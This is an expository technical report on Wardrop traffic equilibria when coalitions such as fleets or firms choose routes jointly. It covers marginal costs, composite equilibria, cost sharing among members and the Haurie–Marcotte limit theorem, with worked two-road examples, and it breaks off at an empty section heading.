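# Wardrop equilibria with coalitions: traffic models in which some travellers choose routes together

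## Route choice by individuals and by groups

A Wardrop equilibrium is a pattern of traffic in which no traveller can shorten her journey by changing route. Transport planners use it to predict how drivers will spread over a road network and to judge what a new bridge or toll would do. The usual model assumes that each traveller has a negligible effect on traffic and chooses her own route. But a dispatcher plans the routes of a whole haulage fleet, and a navigation service can steer thousands of users at once. A coalition is a group of travellers whose routes are chosen jointly to keep their combined travel time low. The theory of Wardrop equilibria with coalitions concerns how traffic settles when coalitions share the roads with each other and with individual travellers, and whether coalitions make journeys faster or slower.

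### The network and its costs

A network is a set of points joined by one-way roads. An origin-destination pair is two points with a given amount of traffic that must travel from the first to the second, and a route is any chain of roads from the origin to the destination. A flow specifies the amount of traffic on each road. It is feasible if it carries all the traffic of every pair from its origin to its destination.

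The total traffic on road $a$ is $x_a$, and the cost to each traveller on it is $c_a(x_a)$. This cost is usually time, but Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) note in *Wardrop Equilibria* that planners can add tolls and other expenses once they have put a monetary value on time. A road's cost stays the same or rises as its traffic increases, and it depends only on the amount of traffic, not on who is travelling. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads.

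These models are all static. *Network Models of Route Choice*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, describes such a model as covering a period short enough for flows to stay roughly constant but long enough for passing fluctuations not to matter. Static models therefore leave out the build-up and clearing of a rush-hour queue.

The smallest network with any choice in it has two parallel roads from one origin to one destination. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, uses one with the costs

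$$c_1(x) = x + 10, \qquad c_2(x) = 10x + 1,$$

and a total traffic of 1, so that $x$ is simply the share of travellers on a road. Road 1 is long and wide: it costs 10 when empty and 11 when everybody is on it. Road 2 is short and narrow. It costs 1 when empty, but it also costs 11 when everybody is on it.

### Wardrop's two principles

How will the travellers divide? The British traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), put forward two criteria. By the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any route not in use. (The modern statement is slightly weaker: an unused route must not be quicker.) In symbols, if a route $r$ carries traffic, then

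$$\sum_{a \in r} c_a(x_a) \;\le\; \sum_{a \in q} c_a(x_a)$$

for every other route $q$ between the same two points. By the second criterion, the average journey time is as low as it can be.

Wardrop thought the first criterion "quite a likely one in practice", since drivers will keep switching routes until nobody can gain by it. He called the second the most efficient because it minimises the vehicle-hours spent on the road. He recognised that drivers also care about the state of the road and the comfort of the drive, but he saw no easy way to allow for that.

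On the two roads, the first principle requires $x + 10 = 10(1-x) + 1$, where $x$ is the share on road 1. Hence $x = 1/11$, and everyone pays $111/11$, about 10.09. For the second principle, add up what all the travellers pay:

$$x(x+10) + (1-x)\bigl(10(1-x)+1\bigr) = 11x^2 - 11x + 11.$$

The average cost is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it is 8.25, about 18 per cent below its equilibrium value. Wardrop's invented example, with three routes, showed only a modest gain.

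The gap arises because individuals have no reason to count the delay they cause others. At the equilibrium, a traveller who moves from road 2 to road 1 gains nothing herself, but she greatly reduces the delay for the 10/11 of the traffic that stays on road 2 and barely slows the 1/11 on road 1. The net saving to other people is 9 per unit of traffic moved. At the optimum, road 1 costs 10.5 and road 2 costs 6, so a traveller who moves from road 2 to road 1 loses 4.5. The net saving to other people is also 4.5 per unit moved, so further moves would bring no overall gain. Individuals would not keep to this pattern, since anybody on road 1 could save 4.5 by switching.

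### Equilibrium as a minimum and as an inequality

Wardrop worked out the case of parallel routes and wrote that on a network the problem "becomes very complicated". The step to general networks came from three researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press brought out as a book in 1956, showed that one can find the equilibrium by minimising a single convex function. For fixed demand the programme is

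$$\min_x \; \sum_a \int_0^{x_a} c_a(z)\,dz \quad \text{over all feasible flows } x.$$

The derivative of the sum with respect to the traffic on road $a$ is $c_a(x_a)$, so shifting a little traffic from one route to another changes the sum at a rate equal to the difference between the two route costs. At a minimum no shift can lower the sum, so no route in use costs more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's first principle. Because the sum is convex, any flow that satisfies this principle is also a minimum. On the two roads the sum is $5.5x^2 - x + 6$, and its derivative, $11x - 1$, is zero at $x = 1/11$.

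The minimised sum is a mathematical device, new at the time, rather than the travellers' total cost, and nobody in the network is trying to minimise it. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, concludes that this was evidently the first time economists had used the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, then recent rules for an optimum under constraints, to formulate a new problem. The fixed-demand version simplifies the book's model, which Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, note let the number of trips vary with their cost. Jorgensen independently proposed the fixed-demand programme in a 1963 master's thesis.

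Beckmann's programme has one restrictive requirement. The cost of a road must depend on the traffic of that road alone, or else any two roads must affect each other equally. Junctions break this rule, since vehicles on a main road may hold up a side street far more than the side street holds up the main road. In such cases there is in general no function to minimise. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, defined equilibrium directly in terms of the flows on roads, with junctions of this sort in mind. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, recognised the definition as a variational inequality, a type of condition that mathematicians had developed for problems in mechanics. A feasible flow $x$ is an equilibrium if and only if

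$$\sum_a c_a(x)\,(y_a - x_a) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every feasible flow } y.$$

Here $c_a(x)$ may depend on the traffic of the whole network. The inequality means that if road costs are held at their present values, no feasible rearrangement of the traffic lowers the total cost. This amounts to equal route costs because, if some travellers were on a higher-cost route, moving them to a lowest-cost one would lower the total and violate the inequality.

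In the two-road example, the test rules out an even split. With half the traffic on each road, road 1 costs 10.5 and road 2 costs 6, so the total cost is 8.25. At those costs, sending everyone by road 2 would reduce the total to 6, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Road 2's cost would actually rise with the extra traffic, but the test holds costs fixed because each traveller has a negligible effect on them. With 1/11 of the traffic on road 1, both roads cost 111/11, so no rearrangement at those costs changes the total, and the split is an equilibrium.

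The inequality matters for coalitions as well as for junctions. A coalition counts the delay that its vehicles cause one another, so the delay counted on the same road can differ between coalitions of different sizes. In general, Beckmann's single function can then no longer be used, but the inequality can include a separate term for each coalition.

### Social cost and the price of anarchy

The social cost of a flow is the travel cost summed over all travellers,

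$$C(x) = \sum_a x_a\, c_a(x_a),$$

and the social optimum is the feasible flow that makes it smallest, as in Wardrop's second principle. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. On the two roads it is $10.09/8.25$, or about 1.22. One can also ask for the largest value that the ratio takes over a whole class of networks, which is how Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, use the term.

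For individuals and affine costs (a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, as on the two roads) the price of anarchy is 4/3, a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos. Correa and Stier-Moses give a proof that takes only a few lines and rests on the variational inequality. Let $x$ be the equilibrium and $y$ the optimum. The inequality gives

$$C(x) \;\le\; \sum_a c_a(x_a)\,y_a \;=\; C(y) + \sum_a y_a\bigl(c_a(x_a) - c_a(y_a)\bigr).$$

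If $c_a(z) = \alpha z + \beta$ with nonnegative coefficients, each term of the last sum is $\alpha\, y_a(x_a - y_a)$. This is at most $\alpha x_a^2/4$, which is at most a quarter of $x_a c_a(x_a)$. Therefore $C(x) \le C(y) + C(x)/4$, which rearranges to $C(x) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,C(y)$.

The argument holds for any network, and two parallel roads are enough to reach the bound. Suppose one road has a cost of 1 whatever its traffic and the other has a cost of $x$, the share of travellers using it. Individuals all take the second road, at a cost of 1 each, whereas an even split would average 3/4. The bound depends heavily on the cost functions. If the second road's cost is $x^n$ instead, the equilibrium cost is still 1 but the optimal cost falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so the ratio has no upper limit over all possible cost functions.

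### Individuals, coalitions and indivisible players

In this report, an individual is a traveller of the kind Wardrop had in mind, one so small that her own choice of route does not affect congestion. Game theorists call her a nonatomic player. A coalition controls a noticeable amount of traffic and may divide it among routes in any proportion. The technical literature calls it an atomic splittable player. An indivisible player (atomic unsplittable) also controls a noticeable amount of traffic but must send all of it along one route.

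The differences are large even on two roads. When individuals choose their own routes, one unit of traffic has a total cost of 10.09. When a single coalition controls all the traffic, the total is 8.25, because minimising the coalition's cost is then the same as minimising the social cost. A single indivisible player with the same traffic incurs a cost of 11 on either road, which is more than the individuals incur without any coordination. The coalition does so well here because it can divide its traffic between the roads, not simply because it is large.

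When there are several coalitions, the natural equilibrium concept is a Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can lower its total travel cost by changing only its own routes. If there are also individual travellers, a composite equilibrium adds the condition that each of them is on a lowest-cost route. Haurie and Marcotte proved that Nash equilibria approach Wardrop's equilibrium as the number of coalitions grows and each becomes small.

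Wan treats a coalition of individuals and one large player with divisible traffic as the same, because both have the same options and the same aim. Suppose a coordinator assigns a road to each member of a coalition of total weight $T$. Road costs depend on how much traffic each road carries, not on who is travelling, so all that matters about her assignment is how much of the coalition ends up on each road. Those amounts must be nonnegative and add up to $T$, and since each member is negligibly small, she can produce any such list of amounts. A large player dividing a traffic of $T$ chooses from the same lists. Both minimise $\sum_a x_a^k\, c_a(x_a)$, where $x_a^k$ is the traffic of coalition $k$ on road $a$.

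The equivalence does not account for how the cost is divided among the members. If all travellers on the two roads form one coalition, half of them have a travel cost of 6 and the other half 10.5, but without the coalition the second half would have had a lower cost of 10.09. This division does not matter to a single large player who bears the total cost, but it might matter to commuters.

Treating a group as a single player is easiest to justify for freight, because goods have no preferences about their route. Cominetti and colleagues model shipping firms that send goods by lorry, train, ship and plane over links whose price and delay both rise with use. Such a firm may well send part of its cargo by a more expensive route to relieve a bottleneck for the rest. They add that some firms keep each shipment together to avoid losing items, and these firms are closer to indivisible players. *Monotonicity,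 Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) lists scheduling, network design and facility location among the uses of the same mathematics outside transport.

Vehicle fleets are a second case. In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026), a coordinator routes a fleet to minimise its total travel time, while the remaining drivers follow Wardrop's first principle, given their beliefs about uncertain road conditions. The result is a composite equilibrium with one coalition, extended to include uncertainty.

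Route guidance is harder to fit into a coalition model, because drivers can ignore the recommended route. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) accounts for this by limiting each navigation platform to routes that its users will accept. Within that limit, the platform minimises its users' expected total travel cost. A user accepts a route unless she expects to save more than some tolerance by deviating. In the two-road example, a platform that served everyone could reach the optimum only if its users would forgo a saving of 4.5. With zero tolerance and no uncertainty about the roads, it could do no better than the Wardrop equilibrium.

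Joint control of routes does not guarantee that anyone is minimising the group's cost. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) considers an operator of self-driving cars that wants as many customers as possible, when customers can go back to choosing their own routes. If drivers differ from one another, the operator does best by varying routes unpredictably from day to day, choosing each day which cars to send into congestion. The operator controls a large, divisible amount of traffic, but it is not a coalition in the sense of this theory, and results about coalitions do not apply to it without further argument.

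## How a coalition splits its traffic

A dispatcher who wants to keep her fleet's combined travel time low must weigh the time each vehicle saves on a quicker route against the delay it causes the rest of the fleet. If she sent every vehicle by the quickest route, they would slow one another down. With a little calculus, this trade-off becomes a rule much like Wardrop's first principle, with one extra term.

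### The marginal cost to a coalition

A coalition $k$ with traffic $x_a^k$ on each road $a$ has, as before, the total cost

$$u^k = \sum_a x_a^k\, c_a(x_a).$$

Now let the coordinator add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of traffic to road $a$ while everybody outside the coalition stays put. The added traffic pays $\varepsilon\, c_a(x_a)$. It also raises the cost of the road by about $\varepsilon\, c_a'(x_a)$, where $c_a'$ is the slope of the cost function, and the coalition's $x_a^k$ units already on the road all pay that increase. Per unit added, the coalition's cost therefore rises by

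$$\hat c_a^{\,k} = c_a(x_a) + x_a^k\, c_a'(x_a).$$

This is the marginal cost to the coalition, the derivative of $u^k$ with respect to $x_a^k$. The marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its roads.

When a coalition responds optimally to everyone else's traffic, all the routes it uses between the same two points have the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. Otherwise, the coordinator could reduce the coalition's total cost by moving a little traffic to a route with a lower marginal cost. On parallel roads, each road is a route, so the rule applies directly to the roads. Routes with equal marginal costs usually have different journey times, so some members travel for longer than others.

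The extra term covers only the delay to the coalition's own members. The coalition ignores the same delay to the other $x_a - x_a^k$ travellers on the road. For an individual, the term vanishes because she controls no other traffic, and the rule reduces to Wardrop's first principle. For a coalition of everyone, $x_a^k = x_a$, and the marginal cost becomes $c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a)$, the derivative of the social cost, which this coalition minimizes.

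Between these extremes, how a coalition splits its traffic depends on its size. Wan proves that on parallel roads a larger coalition puts more traffic than a smaller one on every road the smaller one uses, and may also use roads the smaller one avoids. Every road a coalition uses is faster than any road it doesn't use. In *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, Wan (2015) describes small players as free riders who keep to the fastest roads, while big ones accept slower roads because much of the congestion they would cause on the fastest roads would delay their own traffic.

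A coalition behaves differently from a group of altruistic drivers, although the formulas look alike. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studies self-driving vehicles that each choose a route to lower the social cost. Each such vehicle counts the delay it causes to all traffic, $x_a c_a'(x_a)$, however few vehicles of its kind there are. If half the traffic on the two roads of the running example follows this rule, all of that half takes road 1 and the individuals take road 2. This is the social optimum, but it leaves the altruists worse off than at the Wardrop equilibrium. A coalition of the same size sends only a little over half its members by road 1, as the calculation below shows.

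### Composite equilibrium

Most roads carry both coalition members and individuals who choose their own routes. Harker (1988) noted in *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks* that traffic models usually made either all travellers cooperate or none of them. With freight and city traffic in mind, he let the travellers of each origin-destination pair do either. Wan credits him with the first study of coalitions and individuals in the same game, and adopts his definition of a composite equilibrium, in which every individual is on a lowest-cost route and every coalition $k$ has the lowest total cost $u^k$ it can reach, given everybody else's routes.

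The vocabulary varies. Harker's title refers to multiple behaviours, and Shimkin, in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*, refers to a mixed Nash–Wardrop model. Scrimali (2007), in *Quasi-variational inequality formulation of the mixed equilibrium in multiclass routing games*, calls the two kinds of player group users and individual users. Yang, Zhang and Meng (2007), in *Stackelberg games and multiple equilibrium behaviors on networks*, add a player who seeks the system optimum to the individuals and competing firms.

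The definition asks for two different things, a property of routes for individuals and a minimum for coalitions. Shimkin mentions a way to bring them together: replace each class of individuals by a single large player with a suitably chosen cost. Beckmann's sum of integrals, from the previous section, supplies that cost. If $x_a^0$ is the individuals' traffic on road $a$ and $x_a^{-0}$ is that of all the coalitions, the fictitious player minimises

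$$\sum_a \int_0^{x_a^0} c_a\bigl(z + x_a^{-0}\bigr)\,dz.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_a^0$ is $c_a(x_a)$, with no extra term, so this fictitious player splits the individuals among the routes as they would split on their own. A composite equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium among finitely many players, including the fictitious one.

### One inequality for everybody

A variational inequality can express both conditions at once. Let $x$ be a feasible flow, with the individuals' part $x^0$ and a part $x^k$ for each coalition. It is a composite equilibrium if and only if

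$$\sum_a c_a(x_a)\,(y_a^0 - x_a^0) \;+\; \sum_k \sum_a \bigl[c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a)\bigr](y_a^k - x_a^k) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every feasible flow $y$. The test is the same as for individuals alone, except that marginal costs replace plain costs for the coalitions.

An equilibrium satisfies this inequality because each group's sum is nonnegative, and so their total is too. For the individuals, the first sum is nonnegative by the inequality of Smith and Dafermos, which holds whenever they satisfy Wardrop's first principle. If a coalition moves its traffic a small step from $x^k$ towards another feasible $y^k$, its cost changes at the rate $\sum_a \hat c_a^{\,k}(y_a^k - x_a^k)$. This rate cannot be negative at equilibrium, because the step would then reduce the coalition's cost and $x^k$ would not be its best reply.

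The converse starts from the single inequality. Because it holds for every feasible $y$, it holds for those in which only one group changes its routes. All the other terms are then zero, which leaves a separate inequality for that group. For the individuals this is again the inequality of Smith and Dafermos, which puts them on lowest-cost routes. For a coalition it says only that no small step lowers the cost, and here the proof needs convexity. If $c_a$ is increasing and convex, then $u^k$ is a convex function of the coalition's own traffic, and a convex function lies above its tangents:

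$$u^k(y^k) \;\ge\; u^k(x^k) + \sum_a \hat c_a^{\,k}\,(y_a^k - x_a^k) \;\ge\; u^k(x^k),$$

with everyone else's traffic held fixed. So no large change helps either, and $x^k$ is a best reply.

Without convexity, the last step can fail. Suppose two identical roads each have a cost per unit of traffic that is 1 up to a traffic of 0.4, climbs smoothly to 2 by 0.45 and stays there. A coalition controls all the traffic, which totals one unit. If it sends half along each road, the marginal cost is 2 on both, and the inequality holds. A split of 0.4 and 0.6 would cut the total cost from 2 to 1.6, but a coordinator who tested only small changes to the even split would never find it.

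The same distinction appears in Yi and Wei's paper. They don't need convexity to prove that an equilibrium with altruistic vehicles exists, because each vehicle considers only its own negligible move. But they assume convex travel times to show that a central controller routing all those vehicles for the social good would reach the same outcome.

### One coalition on the two roads

In the earlier example, where the roads have costs $x+10$ and $10x+1$, 1/11 of the traffic was on road 1 at the Wardrop equilibrium. Now suppose a coalition of size $T$ forms, while the other $1-T$ of the travellers still choose individually.

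Wan finds that a coalition no larger than 1/10 leaves road traffic unchanged. While both roads have the same cost, the coalition's marginal costs are equal when $x_1^k \cdot 1 = x_2^k \cdot 10$, so it puts ten times as many members on road 1 as on road 2. Individuals offset this by switching from road 1 to road 2, which keeps the total on road 1 at 1/11. At $T = 1/10$ the coalition supplies all of road 1's traffic, so no individuals remain there to offset any further increase.

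Above that size every individual takes road 2. If the coalition sends $y$ by road 1 and $T-y$ by road 2, its marginal costs are

$$(y + 10) + y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(10(1-y) + 1\bigr) + 10(T-y).$$

Setting them equal gives $22y = 1 + 10T$, so

$$y = \frac{1+10T}{22}.$$

When half the travellers belong to the coalition, $y = 3/11$. The cost is then 10.27 on road 1 and 8.27 on road 2, which confirms that the individuals are right to stay on road 2. For the coalition, the extra term adds 0.27 on road 1 and 2.27 on road 2, so the marginal cost is 10.55 on both. The average cost is 9.36 for coalition members and 8.82 for all travellers.

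| Coalition size $T$ | Traffic on road 1 | Individuals' cost | Members' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 9.41 | 9.89 | 9.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 8.27 | 9.36 | 8.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 7.14 | 8.81 | 8.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | – | 8.25 | 8.25 |

Once $T$ exceeds 1/10, both groups have a lower cost than at the Wardrop equilibrium, because the coalition moves traffic off the crowded road 2. The individuals gain more than the members do, which gives members a reason to leave. A coalition with half the traffic still moves much less of it to road 1 than the optimum requires. Moving another unit there from road 2 would reduce the individuals' combined cost by 5, but the coalition ignores that saving.

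Wan also considers a second coalition forming among the individuals. If the first coalition has size 1/2 and the second, of size $S$, keeps all its members on road 2, the second coalition's marginal cost is $8.27 + 10S$ on road 2 and 10.27 on road 1. It therefore has no reason to send anyone by road 1 unless $S$ exceeds 1/5. Up to that size, its members travel exactly as they would as individuals, and the traffic does not change.

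If two coalitions of 1/2 each share the roads, each sends 2/11 by road 1, as Wan calculates in the 2015 paper. The total on road 1 is 4/11, more than the 3/11 that a single coalition of one half sends but less than the 1/2 that a coalition of everyone would send. These flows give an average cost of 8.45. (The paper prints a social cost of 8.28, which does not match its own flows.)

### Sharing the cost among members

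The coalition of half the travellers divides its cost unevenly among its members, as a coalition of everyone does. Six of every eleven members take road 1 and each incur a cost of 10.27, more than the 10.09 they would have incurred if no coalition had formed. The other five each incur a cost of 8.27.

Some coalitions avoid this conflict. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles, 10 of them self-driving, on a network with two routes and traffic lights that adapt to demand. No vehicle could gain by switching from the usual route on its own, but three self-driving vehicles that switched together all arrived sooner. The adaptive lights matter to this result, and the static model does not include them. When the gains are uneven, Psarou and colleagues expect a coalition to last as long as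 no outsider wants to join it and its members can agree on how to share the gains.

Side payments are the most direct way to equalize members' costs. Each member on road 2 pays 12/11, about 1.09, into a fund, and each member on road 1 receives 10/11, about 0.91, from it. The fund balances, and every member has a net cost of 9.36. This assumes that members can put a price on their time and agree on that price.

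Members who make the same journey every day can rotate instead. Over eleven days, each spends six on road 1 and five on road 2, for an average of 9.36 a day. A daily lottery with a 6/11 chance of road 1 gives the same average in expectation, but a short run of bad luck can leave a member well behind the others. *Sequential Online Chore Division for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Formation* (2021) proposes much the same three remedies for a related problem, in which one vehicle must lead a convoy so that the others can save by following. The followers pay the leader, or the vehicles rely on repeated encounters to even out the burden in expectation, or they take turns leading within a single trip.

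People can sometimes learn to rotate routes without a coordinator. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs of people choose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times. If both took the freeway, neither scored anything. If they split up, the one on the freeway scored 300 points and the other lost 100, so a pair that took turns averaged 100 points each per round. Seventeen pairs settled into lasting cooperation, usually after long trial and error, and seven never did. Groups of four found the pattern harder to discover unless their members had already learnt it in pairs. These groups were tiny and had nobody in charge, and the experimenters had hinted that varying one's choices would help. With a coordinator assigning the turns, people would not have to discover the pattern, but each could still gain briefly by staying on the freeway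 when her turn was over.

Strict rotation also does not account for the fact that a delay may matter more on some days than on others. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) addresses this with credits that commuters exchange for the use of one of two routes, at prices designed to bring about the system optimum. *Urgency-aware Routing in Single Origin-destination Itineraries through Artificial Currencies* (2023) treats any number of parallel routes. Travellers earn credits on the less comfortable routes and spend them on the better ones, but they cannot buy or trade credits or go into debt. A commuter can therefore save her credits for mornings when she is in a hurry.

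## Haurie and Marcotte's network game and its limit

A single coalition with half the travellers lowers everybody's cost on the two roads, but one with a tenth of them changes nothing. If every traveller instead belongs to one of a great many small coalitions, each coalition has hardly any traffic of its own to delay. It should therefore choose routes much as an individual does, and the traffic should come close to a Wardrop equilibrium. Haurie and Marcotte proved that it does in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, a 1983 research report that became a journal article in 1985. Correa and Stier-Moses credit Charnes and Cooper with first noticing that the two kinds of equilibrium are related, in a paper for a 1959 symposium at General Motors' research laboratories.

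### Firms that choose quantities and routes

Haurie and Marcotte's game places the firms of a Cournot oligopoly on a congested transport network. In this type of market, which Augustin Cournot described in 1838, a few firms each decide how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Each player in the game has an origin-destination pair and faces a demand function at the destination, which gives the amount customers there will buy at each price. The player therefore chooses a quantity and the routes for sending it. A Nash-Cournot equilibrium is a pattern of shipments in which no player can raise its profit by changing its own quantity or routes.

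Let $q_k$ be the quantity that player $k$ ships, $Q_d$ the total that arrives at its destination $d$, and $p_d(Q_d)$ the price at which customers there will buy that total. If the goods cost nothing to produce, the player's profit is

$$\pi^k = q_k\, p_d(Q_d) - \sum_a x_a^k\, c_a(x_a).$$

The second term is the total travel cost that a coalition minimises. The first term adds a trade-off between selling more and keeping the price high. One more unit sells for $p_d(Q_d)$, but it also lowers the price of the $q_k$ units that the player was already selling, so revenue rises by only $p_d(Q_d) + q_k\, p_d'(Q_d)$, where the slope $p_d'$ is negative. This increase is the player's marginal revenue. A player that ships anything keeps adding units until its marginal revenue equals the marginal cost of the routes it uses. It ignores the lower price that other sellers receive, just as it ignores the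 delay it causes to other people's traffic.

The variational inequality for this equilibrium adds the market to the coalitions' inequality from the previous section. For every feasible alternative in which each player $k$ ships $s_k$ by a flow $y^k$,

$$\sum_k \Bigl\{ \sum_a \bigl[c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a)\bigr](y_a^k - x_a^k) - \bigl[p_d(Q_d) + q_k\, p_d'(Q_d)\bigr](s_k - q_k) \Bigr\} \ge 0.$$

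As before, the inequality covers only small changes, so it guarantees an equilibrium only if profit is concave in the player's own choices. Increasing, convex road costs and a price that falls linearly are enough to make profit concave.

Haurie and Marcotte also gave conditions for an equilibrium to exist and to be unique. Richman and Shimkin (2007) point out in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users* that the uniqueness result applies a general condition of Rosen's. Haurie and Marcotte's companion paper, *A game-theoretic approach to network equilibrium* (1986), again covers existence and uniqueness, along with competitive equilibrium, in which no seller can influence the price. Marcotte's *Algorithms for the Network Oligopoly Problem* (1987) is about computing such equilibria.

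### A market on the two roads

To see what a choice of quantity adds, suppose that $K$ identical firms ship goods over the two roads, with costs $x+10$ and $10x+1$, to customers who will buy a total of $Q$ at a price of $15 - 2Q$. Each firm has $1/K$ of the traffic on each road and $1/K$ of the sales. If the firms together send $x_1$ by road 1 and $x_2$ by road 2, the marginal costs of the two roads and the marginal revenue must all be equal:

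$$10 + \tfrac{K+1}{K}x_1 \;=\; 1 + 10\cdot\tfrac{K+1}{K}x_2 \;=\; 15 - 2\cdot\tfrac{K+1}{K}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The solution is $x_1 = x_2 = K/(K+1)$.

| Number of firms | Total shipped | Price | Cost on road 1 | Cost on road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 10.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 12.33 | 10.67 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 11.36 | 10.91 | 10.09 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

A single firm ships one unit and divides it evenly across the roads, as a coalition of everyone divides a traffic of 1. But here the roads are uncrowded partly because the firm ships less to keep the price up. As the number of firms grows, total shipments rise towards double that amount, and in the limit the price just covers the cost of transport.

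More competition can leave firms and customers, taken together, worse off. Their combined benefit, which is what customers would have been willing to pay for each unit minus the cost of transport, is 5.75 with one firm, 6 with two and 4 in the limit as the number of firms grows. One firm ships too little, while a great many firms congest the roads so badly that much of the benefit is lost.

The limit is a Wardrop equilibrium with elastic demand, meaning that the amount of travel depends on its cost. Correa and Stier-Moses give the example of drivers who take the subway when the roads are too congested, or cancel a trip that would cost more than it is worth to them. Wardrop's first principle still holds, and the number of trips equals the demand at the resulting cost. On the two roads, at a cost of 11, demand is 2, the total shipped in the last row.

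### From players to coalitions

Haurie and Marcotte wrote about players, and later authors interpreted each player as a coalition of travellers. Wan, for example, describes their theorem as a result about coalitions that split into smaller and smaller ones. This interpretation is exact if each player has a fixed amount of traffic to send, because the player then cannot change its sales revenue and can only minimise its travel cost.

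The translation from firms to coalitions fails when demand is elastic. A firm restricts shipments because a higher price brings it more money, but a coalition of travellers has no customers to charge. If it could decide how many of its members travel, it would compare each trip's value to the traveller with its marginal cost to the coalition. In the example above, a coalition of all potential travellers would make about 1.52 units of trips, while the single firm ships 1. This report therefore holds each coalition's traffic fixed when applying the limit theorem below.

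### Why small players lead to Wardrop's equilibrium

The proof compares two variational inequalities. According to *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018), Haurie and Marcotte argued the same way. The game starts with finitely many players on any network, where player $k$ has traffic $d_k$ and the total is $D$. Road costs are strictly increasing and convex, with continuous slopes, and no route passes through the same point twice. The proof then replaces each player $k$ with $n$ equal players who have the same origin and destination and traffic $d_k/n$ each, so the total stays the same.

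Let $x$ be a Nash equilibrium among these smaller players, and let $i$ run over all of them. The Nash inequality separates into two sums:

$$\sum_a c_a(x_a)(y_a - x_a) \;+\; \sum_i \sum_a x_a^i\, c_a'(x_a)(y_a^i - x_a^i) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first sum depends only on the total traffic on each road and also appears in the inequality of Smith and Dafermos for individuals. The second comes from the delay that players cause to their own traffic. Any feasible total flow $y$ can be divided among the small players, so the inequality holds for every such $y$.

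It remains to show that the second sum cannot be large. No player has more traffic on a road than it has altogether, so $x_a^i$ is at most $\delta$, the size of the largest player, which is proportional to $1/n$. Let $M$ be the steepest slope that any road cost has for traffic between 0 and $D$, and let $A$ be the number of roads. Leaving out the negative terms $-(x_a^i)^2 c_a'(x_a)$ can only increase the second sum, and what remains is at most $\delta M \sum_a y_a$. Since no road carries more than $D$, this is at most $\delta M A D$. Therefore

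$$\sum_a c_a(x_a)(y_a - x_a) \;\ge\; -\delta M A D \qquad \text{for every feasible flow } y.$$

This is Wardrop's inequality with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The feasible flows form a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of these equilibria converges as $n$ grows. The costs are continuous and the error tends to zero, so the limit satisfies Wardrop's inequality exactly. Because costs are strictly increasing, only one pattern of traffic on the roads satisfies it. Every convergent sequence of equilibria therefore has this pattern as its limit, so the traffic converges to it as $n$ grows.

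This argument depends on the size of the largest player, not the number of players. If one coalition keeps half the travellers while the other half is divided among a million players, $\delta$ stays at 1/2 and the theorem does not apply.

With elastic demand there is one more term, $q_k\,p_d'(Q_d)$, which also vanishes as each player's shipment tends to zero, provided the small firms sell in a shared market. Suppose instead that when a firm splits into $n$ parts, each part gets exclusive access to an $n$th of the customers. Each part is then a small monopolist. A change in its sales moves its price $n$ times as much as the same change would in the shared market, which cancels the effect of its smaller size. Prices stay above cost however many firms there are, although each firm's influence on congestion still disappears.

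### What converges and what need not

The limit in Haurie and Marcotte's abstract concerns the vector of total flows, which is the traffic on each road summed over all players. These totals do not determine who travels where. In the two-road example, a Wardrop equilibrium requires 1/11 of the travellers to take road 1, but it can be any 1/11 because both roads are then equally good for every traveller. The road totals may not determine the number of travellers on each route either. If two roads lead to a junction and two lead away from it, travellers can combine them into routes in different ways that put the same traffic on each road.

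Jacquot and Wan show that each player's own pattern of traffic converges if each player has its own preference. A player might have a favourite way of dividing its traffic and incur a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from that division. Their bound on the error grows without limit as the weight of the penalty falls to zero. This is expected, because without such preferences small players have almost no reason to favour one used route over another.

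If a road's cost is flat over some range of traffic, there may be several Wardrop equilibria with different traffic, and the small players' equilibria need not converge to any one of them. The road costs still converge because, as Correa and Stier-Moses note, each road has the same cost in every Wardrop equilibrium as long as costs never fall when traffic rises.

### Equal coalitions on the two roads

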